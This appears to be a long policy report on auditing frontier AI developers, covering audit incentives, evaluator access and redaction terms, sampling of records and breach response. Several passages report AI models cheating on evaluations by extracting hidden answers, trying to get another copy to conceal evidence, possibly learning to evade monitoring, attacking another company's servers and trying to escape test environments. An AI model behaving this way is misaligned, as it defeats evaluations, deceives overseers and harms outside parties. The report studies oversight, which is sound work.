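The best evidence that payment affects what auditors report comes from pollution control in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the environmental regulator in the state of Gujarat. Plants likely to pollute had to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollutants in its water and air.

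The existing safeguards required audit teams to get a new certificate every two years, stopped a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator bar auditors who filed false reports. Even so, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors often did not take all the measurements.

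The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them in a treatment group and left the other 240 under the old system. For treatment plants, they made four changes:

- **Assignment.** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- **Central pay.** A common fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
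- **Back-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically ten days after the auditor's visit.
- **Bonuses.** In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To score accuracy, the researchers subtracted the back-check reading for each pollutant from the auditor's reading and divided the result by the standard deviation of the back-check readings. They averaged the results for water and air. An auditor whose readings matched the back-checks exactly scored 0. The second year's bonus scheme kept average pay at 45,000 rupees, so auditors as a group earned no more than before.

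Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false figures were just below it. Auditors in the treatment group were 80% less likely to do this, a fall of 23 percentage points. They also reported pollution levels 50% to 70% higher than auditors in the control group did. Some audit firms worked in both groups at once, and the difference remained when Duflo and colleagues compared the same firm's reports across the two groups. This makes it unlikely that the treatment group simply had more honest auditors.

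Plants in the treatment group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in an independent survey about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit, so an accurate report posed the greatest risk to those plants.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed, although non-experimental evidence suggests that the bonuses helped. They also think the changes depend on one another. For example, back-checks would do little if plants could still choose their auditors, because auditors known for leniency would continue to attract business.

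### What carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries, and the market for AI reviews is very different. The Gujarat sample had 42 audit firms working in the first year. Six developers signed the White House commitment, and only a few organisations can evaluate their models in depth.

Random assignment would therefore achieve less. Suppose that a lottery gave each of six developers one of three reviewers every year. A developer could no longer choose the most lenient reviewer, but it would meet the same one again every three years on average. Each developer would also make up a sixth of the market, so reviewers would still have some reason to avoid offending it. A biology specialist can't replace a cybersecurity specialist, so each field would need its own lottery, perhaps with only one or two candidates. If developers could reject reviewers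 on security grounds, they could easily regain control over the choice.

Central payment seems easier to copy. If each of the six developers paid $5 million a year into a fund, an administrator could pay reviewers fixed fees from the $30 million. A developer that withdrew because a reviewer upset it would reduce the fund by a sixth, but that reviewer need not lose more than the others. All six could still cut their payments together, so a legal levy or payment several years in advance would be safer. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources, and is paying Accenture directly because neither exists yet.

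Back-checks would work for some parts of a review. A second reviewer could repeat the comparison of the test register with the compute log, or rerun an automated test on a saved copy of the model. With only six reviews a year, a 20% sample of reviews would cover about one developer, so sampling 20% of the findings within every review would be better. If a reviewer misreported k findings, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.8^k, which is 20% for one finding, 49% for three and 67% for five.

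Judgements about danger are much harder to back-check than pollution measurements, because two competent evaluators may honestly disagree about whether a model is safe. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. A bonus for "accuracy" on such questions would reward reviewers for agreeing with the back-checker. The Gujarat scheme therefore suits compliance reviews better than adequacy reviews.

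It also relied on a regulator that could punish plants. A truthful report on a developer's compliance with a voluntary code might embarrass the developer without changing its behavior.

### The pledges of September 2026

In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors, and in October it began giving such access to a team from METR.

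The proposal closely resembles a compliance review during development. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revoke METR's authority. A contract could make revocation harder, for example by requiring six months' notice and letting the reviewer publish its account of why it left.

The White House commitment described earlier, also known as the Accord on Super Intelligence, followed later that month. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised it as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the accord leaves room for later federal legislation.

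According to Anthropic, the signatories pledged to work with independent external "auditors or evaluators". This wording is broad enough that a company could hire a firm that tests its models for cyberattack skills but never checks whether the company followed its own framework. The contract should therefore specify whether the reviewer will check compliance, adequacy or both.

### How thorough a review to buy

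*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), associated with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), proposes four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit justifies. At level 1, auditors typically spend a few weeks on one system. They use several versions of the model through the developer's programming interface and see limited private information about it.

A Level 2 audit takes months at least and covers the company's practices as well as its models. The auditors see internal documents, such as unredacted safety cases, and interview staff from several departments. They also receive records of how the company allocated its computing power, along with samples of its training and testing logs.

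A level 1 audit could easily miss the test skipped on day 40, because it focuses on a particular system and related decisions. A level 2 audit would give auditors the right kind of evidence, but a sample might not be enough. If they looked at logs for two of the five scheduled checks, chosen at random, they would have a 40% chance of picking the missing one. They should ask for all five, which would take little extra time.

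### The shortage of reviewers

Few people can do this work. Homewood and colleagues noted in 2025 that evaluation firms had limited capacity, and OpenAI called that November for continued investment in qualified assessors. Anthropic's arrangement with METR involves six METR staff. The same arrangement at all six White House signatories would need 36 people, not counting any second team hired to check the first team's work.

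The people available also tend to know one another. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) found the same names recurring on the boards and staff lists of the Forum's members. Two evaluation firms may therefore be less independent of each other than they look, which matters if one is supposed to check the other. Strict rules on past employment would reduce conflicts of interest but shrink the pool further, since developers have trained many of the people who understand frontier models.

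Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Half of the combined $2 billion would pay for 500 staff for five years, at $400,000 a year each. Finding and training them may well be harder than paying them, and a workforce built with Anthropic's money might not be independent of Anthropic.

Some White House signatories may not find a firm with both AI expertise and available staff by their end-of-year deadline. They could hire an accounting firm immediately to check the records and add an evaluation firm later, with a completion date in both contracts.

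## Giving the reviewer access and weighing the evidence

An outside reviewer depends on the developer for almost all its evidence. Even a firm with excellent staff and no conflicts of interest will miss the test skipped on day 40 of the hypothetical training run if the developer shows it only policies and organisation charts. The contract therefore has to specify what the reviewer can see, whom it can question and what it can publish.

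### Four sources of evidence

Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence for a compliance review into four groups. Structural evidence, such as public documents and organisation charts, concerns how a company intends to govern itself. Procedural evidence, such as internal reports and system documentation, concerns how the company turns those intentions into procedures. Operational evidence, from staff interviews and outside enquiries, concerns whether people follow the procedures. Technical evidence comes from the models and infrastructure, including code and monitoring systems.

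In the invented run, a reviewer could use them like this:

| Evidence | What the reviewer examines | A breach the reviewer could find | A breach the reviewer would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | The safety framework and the organisation chart | The head of research also monitors risk | Any test that staff skipped |
| Procedural | The test register, signed exceptions and committee minutes | The wrong person approved an exception | A skipped test with no entry in the register |
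| Operational | Interviews with evaluators and research engineers | Engineers took chips that the company had reserved for testing | A breach that nobody noticed or will discuss |
| Technical | The compute log, the scheduler's log and saved copies of the model | No test ran when training passed 8 × 10^25 operations | Pressure on evaluators to choose an easy test |

Homewood and colleagues' minimalist option uses only structural evidence, which can confirm little more than that the company has a sensible plan. Their more ambitious option adds procedural evidence and staff interviews. Even these additions might not uncover the skipped test, because the register contains four satisfactory entries and the interviews help only if somebody mentions the fifth. Only the comprehensive option includes technical evidence. For checks during development, leaving it out to save money seems a mistake. A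 developer that can't afford a comprehensive review could still add the compute log to a modest one.

But technical evidence needs interpretation. In June 2026 METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by estimating its time horizon, roughly the length, in human working time, of the software tasks a model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. When METR discarded those attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. A reviewer who received only a final score, without the record of how the model got it, could have reported any of the three in good faith.

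The same evaluation shows what a reviewer can't learn from outside. OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which the model misbehaved, including attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and shared these incidents. But if a later model appeared to misbehave less, it might have improved or learned to evade the monitoring. METR thought a reviewer couldn't tell which in an ordinary pre-release evaluation, because that would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

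### Confidentiality and security

Deep access increases the damage a careless or dishonest reviewer could do. Homewood and colleagues recommend safeguards used in other sensitive industries: vetting reviewers much as the company vets new employees, giving each person access only to the files their role requires, logging which files they open, and keeping the most sensitive papers in a supervised reading room.

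Most compliance checks need little secret material. A reviewer can find the missing test using only the compute log and the scheduler's log, without seeing the model weights, the training method or the test questions. The developer could give one reviewer read-only access to those logs and let a different specialist examine the saved copies of the model. Someone must still be able to combine the findings. If the contract split the work so strictly that nobody could see both logs, reviewers would miss the breach because of the security rules.

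Some safeguards also give the developer information about the review. A log of opened files protects against theft, but it could let the head of research see that a reviewer has spent two days reading about day 40. The company's security staff should therefore keep that log away from the teams under review. A company could also use vetting to exclude a reviewer with a reputation for being difficult, so the contract can limit the grounds for refusal and require written reasons.

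### Employees who hold back

Some employees are reluctant to talk because they fear retaliation, and a contract cannot easily remove that fear. It may have grown at OpenAI since October 2026, when, according to the Associated Press, the company dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom linked the decision to communications with METR.

Another difficulty is that a reviewer may be restricted in what it can publish. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the evaluation firm Apollo Research on the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. Apollo says it can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

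This rule is defensible because employees can be mistaken, and an engineer's casual remark is a poor basis for a public accusation. But it lets the employer decide whether to confirm testimony against itself, and a request for attestation may reveal who gave the testimony.

A reviewer can reduce the problem by treating interviews as leads. Suppose an engineer mentions that the research team took the test chips around day 40. The reviewer could ask for the scheduler's log for that week and for the weeks around the other four triggers. The request would then look routine, and the finding would rest on the logs instead of the engineer's word.

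### The terms developers have accepted

The terms have changed quickly in 2026. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the published account. METR had an informal understanding that the teams would check only for confidential information, and it changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

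METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a different procedure, which METR had tried earlier in the year with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote a public report on all four companies. They received a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

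METR itself pointed out a weakness in the pilot. Until a company had approved the use of its information, it could leave without public notice, so a company that disliked its private report could have withdrawn without readers ever knowing it took part. METR also mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It admitted that its need for good relations with the companies affected some decisions, such as leaving out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to the assessment.

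In October 2026 Anthropic went further by giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's. They work in company offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, although it can require some redactions. Anthropic said it wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

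OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks. It announced them in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) give more detail.

| Arrangement | Scope | Duration | Publication rights | Redaction rights |
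|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | Two versions of one model, its written reasoning and answers to a questionnaire | One evaluation in June 2026 | OpenAI had to approve the text | OpenAI could block anything that depended on non-public information |
| METR's pilot with four developers | Top internal models, and how each company used and monitored AI | 16 February to 16 March 2026 | No company approval, but companies could leave silently | Companies could remove or anonymise non-public information |
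| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments by six people with access similar to an employee's | From October 2026 | No veto for Anthropic | Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert control during training, testing and internal use | Four months, with six people | Two public reports | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
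| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | A first phase covering that run | Independent, though OpenAI can request a delay | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected alignment tests, transcripts and models | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Transluce controls the text but can't publish results on internal-only models | OpenAI can ask to remove non-public information |
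| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | A first phase from November 2026 | Publishes as work progresses, though mainly advises OpenAI's researchers | OpenAI can remove confidential information |

OpenAI's terms are narrower than it had promised. Mowshowitz recalls that Sam Altman pledged in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access, and Transluce says its own access isn't comparable. Many safety researchers made the same complaint, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz still welcomed the agreements because the assessors are credible and nobody was forcing OpenAI to admit them.

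The scope of a compliance review matters more than its label. OpenAI's initial assessments concentrate on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, the stages that outsiders find hardest to observe. But none of the four assignments is mainly a clause-by-clause comparison of OpenAI's conduct with its safety framework. An assessor might find a dangerous behaviour in a training run without checking whether the company had tested the model on the date it promised.

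Transluce's agreement with OpenAI contains several clauses worth copying. Transluce can ask for more access as it works. OpenAI can refuse, but Transluce will publish what it requested and how any refusal affected its conclusions. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive the complete, unredacted findings. Giving the committee these findings partly makes up for the ban on publishing results about internal-only models, because the committee has the power to halt a release.

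The right to delay publication also needs a limit. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI published principles for outside assessors that include time to fix problems before publication. If an assessor has found a security flaw, a delay protects the public. A delay is harder to justify if the assessor has found that the company skipped a test six months ago, because publishing that doesn't help an attacker. A contract could allow up to 60 days for security flaws and ten for everything else.

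### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough outside examination of a frontier developer so far concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI models do more and more of the work of building their successors, a developer could reach dangerous capabilities before its safeguards, or anyone overseeing them, are ready. METR published two documents about this on 5 November 2026. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates the speed-up, and *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers whether Anthropic described the matter correctly in August.

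METR's work ran from 12 August to 29 October, beginning two months before Anthropic announced the employee-like access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the team's size as the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. The team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. METR took no payment but had free access to Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse data.

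Anthropic gave METR unusually rich evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of it, which includes measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the training compute used in each area, test scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one. METR did not try out the unreleased models and had not asked to, and Anthropic could decline individual requests. So METR relied on the company's records and its staff's explanations of them, and took the underlying measurements largely on trust.

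#### A threshold at twice the normal speed

Anthropic's safety framework contains an early-warning threshold for this risk. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold is met when two conditions hold. First, Anthropic observes or expects progress in its models' capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the increase plausibly results from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

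In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version that METR received was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in that version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

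The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate, so it was not outright false. But a reader would have concluded that Anthropic was safely below its threshold, when the company thought it might have crossed it. Without the private version, a reviewer could only have checked whether the public wording was internally consistent.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These conclusions are compatible, since an early-warning threshold is meant to be set so that models cross it before the danger is high.

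#### What METR concluded

METR estimated that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. Brinsa reports that most of the team, but not everyone, shared this view.

Part of the estimate came from an index that combines many capability tests. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the result fell to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. With much less confidence, it attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI.

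The interviews and surveys alone would have given a very different impression. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the two figures may be consistent. Progress depends on computing power for experiments as well as researchers' time, so doubling overall progress might require making researchers ten times faster. This is plausible, but it depends on a simple economic model. One employee also told METR that hiring was probably the biggest cause of the acceleration.

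Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic was more cautious in its share filing, writing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The disagreement is hard to resolve because METR's comparison differs slightly from the framework's. If Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, doubling it would be a smaller achievement than doubling the fastest earlier rate.

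The framework also doesn't specify which estimate counts. Anthropic's central estimate was 1.9 and the upper end of its 95% interval was 2.8, so a threshold of 2 would have required Anthropic to act if it applied to the upper end, but not if it applied to the central estimate. A control would have to specify the measure, the baseline period and the degree of certainty in advance. Otherwise the developer will choose them when it already knows the result.

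#### What Anthropic removed

METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material included estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. Cotra adds that METR's reasons for believing AI was the main cause of the current acceleration are missing.

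Anthropic said the redacted information could help other AI developers go faster. This is a serious argument, because publishing ways to speed up AI research would worsen the risk that METR was studying. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. METR recorded the explanation without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

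METR's right to discuss the redactions was therefore valuable. Its approach to transparency, which it had published in October, allowed it to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't describe. Readers know that the case for the 80% estimate is largely hidden, so they can trust the estimate less.

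The formal terms can be misleading, as a comparison with an earlier review shows. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole publication, yet Anthropic removed nothing. But that review was relatively light and used only Anthropic's internal risk report, so there was probably less to hide. For the November assessment, METR had more freedom to publish and much more information, most of which it couldn't pass on.

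Bot Mutiny reports that during the review Anthropic also dropped one of METR's planned checks, on how the company divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. The reason may have been innocent, but a developer with the power to cancel part of a review midway could use it to stop a part that is going badly. A contract should therefore fix the list of questions at the start and require a published explanation for any change.

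One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague who had no such conflict check that person's work. It also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Since readers can't examine the evidence, they have to judge how well METR resisted that pressure. A developer could make that judgement easier by showing the unredacted evidence to a second reviewer, who would publish only whether they agreed with the first. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should see the full report.

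### How many records to check

Even a reviewer with full access can't read everything, so it has to sample. If a share p of the records shows a breach and the reviewer picks n records at random, the chance of finding at least one breach is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose 5% of a developer's test records show a breach, such as a missing signature or a test that finished late. A sample of 20 would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of including at least one of these records, so more than a third of such reviews would find nothing wrong. To have a 95% chance of finding a breach, the reviewer would need about 59 records.

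The formula assumes that there are many records, that the reviewer chooses its sample at random and that it recognises any breach it sees. The number of records makes only a small difference. If the developer had 200 records, ten of them showing a breach, the chance of finding at least one breach in a sample of 20 would be 66% instead of 64%. Random selection matters far more, because the calculation no longer holds if the developer picks the 20 records.

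Above all, the formula assumes that nobody has falsified the records. If staff had rewritten half of the bad records to look normal, only 2.5% of all records would still show a breach. A sample of 20 would include one 40% of the time, and the reviewer would need 119 records for a 95% chance. If staff had rewritten all the bad records, no sample of any size would reveal a breach. The reviewer should therefore compare each sampled record with a source that another team controls, such as the scheduler's log.

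A skipped test leaves no entry in the register, so the reviewer should sample from the trigger points in the compute log instead.

Sampling also tends to miss rare breaches. If one record in 400 shows a breach, a sample of 20 has a 5% chance of including it. That may be acceptable for late paperwork, but the reviewer should examine every decision that could lead to a disaster, such as approving the release of a model or overriding a safeguard.

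### What a clean report is worth

Outsiders usually see only the reviewer's conclusion. How much they should trust it depends on how common breaches are and how good the reviewer is at finding them. Nobody has reliable figures on either for AI developers, so the numbers here are invented.

Suppose that 20% of developers are in breach of their codes. A reviewer catches 60% of real breaches and wrongly reports a breach at 5% of compliant developers. For 100 developers, the results would be:

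| | Reviewer reports a breach | Clean report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In breach | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Compliant | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

Eight of the 84 clean reports would be wrong, so a developer with a clean report would still have about a 9.5% chance of being in breach. That is roughly half the initial 20%, so a clean report is useful evidence of compliance but well short of a guarantee.

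Better access would make clean reports much more reliable. If technical evidence let the reviewer catch 90% of breaches, only two of the 20 developers in breach would get clean reports, and the chance that a developer with a clean report was in breach would fall to 2.6%.

Dishonest records would have the opposite effect. If half of the developers in breach falsified their records well enough to fool the reviewer, the reviewer would catch only six of the 20. Then 14 of 90 clean reports would be wrong, raising the chance of a breach after a clean report to about 16%. Developers with honest records could produce the same result by using their redaction rights to turn half of the adverse reports on real breaches into clean ones.

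If all 16 developers with adverse findings could silently withdraw before publication, the public would see only the 84 clean reports. Each would be as reliable as before, with a 9.5% chance of a breach. But outsiders couldn't tell the developers that withdrew from companies that had never hired a reviewer, so the 12 real breaches among the 16 adverse findings would stay secret. A developer should therefore announce a review when it begins and give the date by which the reviewer will publish.

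Four of the 16 adverse findings would also be wrong. Before publishing an adverse finding, the reviewer should give the developer a few days to produce any missed evidence, such as a test result that staff saved in the wrong place.

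## Responding to a breach

A developer has to act on a confirmed finding of non-compliance, and it should have a written procedure for doing so before a breach occurs. Without one, the people under most pressure to finish the model will probably decide how serious the breach is, whether work stops and who hears about it. The procedure should cover recording the breach, grading its severity, deciding whether to stop work, correcting the fault, verifying the correction and disclosing what happened.

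A breach is a failure to follow the code, while an incident is an event that causes harm. The developer's skipped test on day 40 of the hypothetical training run was a breach, but as far as anyone knows it harmed nobody. An incident can also happen without a breach, as when thieves steal model weights from a company that followed every clause of its framework. The difference matters because most legal deadlines apply to incidents.

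### Recording and grading

The record should begin when someone first suspects a breach, even if confirming it takes another week. In the invented run, an auditor notices the missing test on day 60. The entry should state the requirement at issue, what seems to have happened, who noticed and when, and which copies of the model are affected. The auditor should also ask the computing team to preserve the relevant logs, because clusters often overwrite old ones automatically.

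A developer could use a scale like this one:

| Grade | What happened | Example | Effect on work | Who can close it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | The safeguard worked, but the record is late or incomplete | The owner signs an entry three days late | Work continues | Chief audit executive |
| Serious | A required test or safeguard was missing or failed | The evaluation team skips the test on day 40 | The affected activity pauses until the test or safeguard is in place | Chief audit executive, after telling the board committee |
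| Critical | Outsiders suffered harm, a model passed a danger threshold without the required safeguards, or someone falsified a record | A model under test breaks into another company's server | The affected activity stops, along with anything that shares the fault | Board committee |

A breach's grade should reflect what could plausibly have happened. On day 60 nobody knows whether the model had already passed the alert level for biology by day 40, so the breach starts as serious. If the saved copy later scores low, the chief audit executive can lower the grade and record why. A developer that started at "minor" would keep training while it waited for the answer. The team at fault shouldn't choose the grade. Several minor breaches of the same control should count as one serious breach.

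### Whether work stops

Homewood and colleagues compare three responses to a finding of non-compliance. The company can carry on as planned, delay certain actions until it complies in key areas, or delay them until it complies in every area. These actions could include training a model, using it internally, releasing it or publishing its weights.

A company that doesn't delay any actions because of a breach keeps its flexibility, which may make a first review easier to accept, but it has little incentive to fix what the reviewer finds. Requiring full compliance before actions go ahead gives the strongest incentive, but then a late signature could hold up a release. Homewood and colleagues don't recommend this even in their comprehensive option, which delays actions only until the company complies in key areas.

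Under that middle course, the company could choose to delay work only for the findings it agrees with, so it would have a reason to dispute any finding that threatened a release date. To prevent this, it should name the key areas and the actions in writing before the review, and let the board committee settle disputes.

In the hypothetical run, the key area would be testing at trigger points and the action would be further training. If the missing test takes two days, pausing training for it would lengthen a 100-day run by about 2%, which seems a modest delay for learning whether the model is dangerous.

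Someone also has to decide when a rule about stopping work applies. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Fortune (2026) that the model involved seemed to meet OpenAI's "Critical" criteria for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework requires specific safeguards before development of such a model can continue. Calvin asked whether OpenAI disputed the classification, which the framework leaves to OpenAI. A developer could reduce such doubts by naming the person who classifies a model after an incident and giving them a few days to do it.

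### Exceptions

Sometimes a developer has a good reason not to follow its code, such as a fault in the testing software. The person who grants an exception shouldn't gain from it, which rules out the head of research. In the 1,500-person company, the chief risk officer could grant short exceptions to research and product teams. But the evaluation team reports to the chief risk officer, so its requests should go to the chair of the board committee. Auditors should see every exception within a day, but they shouldn't grant any, because they would then have to check their own decisions.

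Suppose the software fails on day 39, and the committee's chair gives the evaluation team until day 45 instead of day 42 to finish the day-40 test. If the software still doesn't work on day 45, training pauses unless the chair renews the exception. Without an expiry date, the exception might also excuse the team from the next test on day 80, when the model has had twice as much training. A permanent exception in effect amends the code, so it should go through the amendment procedure.

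A written reason for an exception helps a later reviewer tell whether a fault made it necessary or it was merely convenient. Reasons also reveal patterns. If the reason given for four exceptions is a shortage of chips, the evaluation team probably needs a larger reserve. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires more than a reason when a developer departs from certain listed security measures. The developer must adopt an alternative that achieves the same objective and justify it in the Model Report. An exception to a safety test could carry a similar condition, such as a temporary ban on giving the model new tools.

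### The Midas Project's allegations against OpenAI

A company can avoid a commitment without an exception if it can interpret the clause in its own favour. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Nolan (2026) gives both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The model was the first that OpenAI had rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that this rating triggered extra safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have implemented them. Since California's law requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, the omission would also have been illegal.

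OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, because the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, though Calvin didn't find it so, and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report published with the model. Its proxy tests and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found no long-range autonomy. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked it, because a less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for autonomous work.

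OpenAI was uncertain about both parts of its test. In the model's system card, it wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the High threshold for cybersecurity, but it applied the associated safeguards anyway. It also had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, and it relied on the proxy tests for that part. OpenAI may have intended its reading of the clause all along. But a company that finds an ambiguity shortly before a release should ask its oversight body for a ruling and publish it before releasing the model.

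*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes another allegation, which The Midas Project made in September. In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework, the document that California's law requires. In it, OpenAI committed to assigning each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI's reports on the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra did not include these tiers.

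OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied with the law. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and said the newer document explained how its practices aligned with regulatory requirements. The Midas Project pointed out that the older framework doesn't assess loss of control. This allegation looks stronger than February's because it depends on whether a rating exists and much less on how to interpret a sentence.

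Neither allegation had led to a public ruling by early December 2026. In February the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, not over either allegation. The legal grounds were unfair competition and public nuisance, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

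### Correcting the fault and checking the correction

Running the missing test wouldn't stop the evaluation team from skipping another one. In the hypothetical run, the research engineers had taken the chips, so the developer should reserve chips that only the evaluation team can release. It should also look for the same fault elsewhere, for example by comparing the registers and compute logs of its other training runs.

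Anthropic responded in two ways to cybersecurity incidents in July 2026, in which its models took offensive actions during security exercises. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic monitor that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched transcripts of recent internal evaluations of its unreleased models. It found no case in which a model had broken out of its isolated test environment to reach forbidden external resources. It found several configuration errors that models had used, but none had compromised outside systems.

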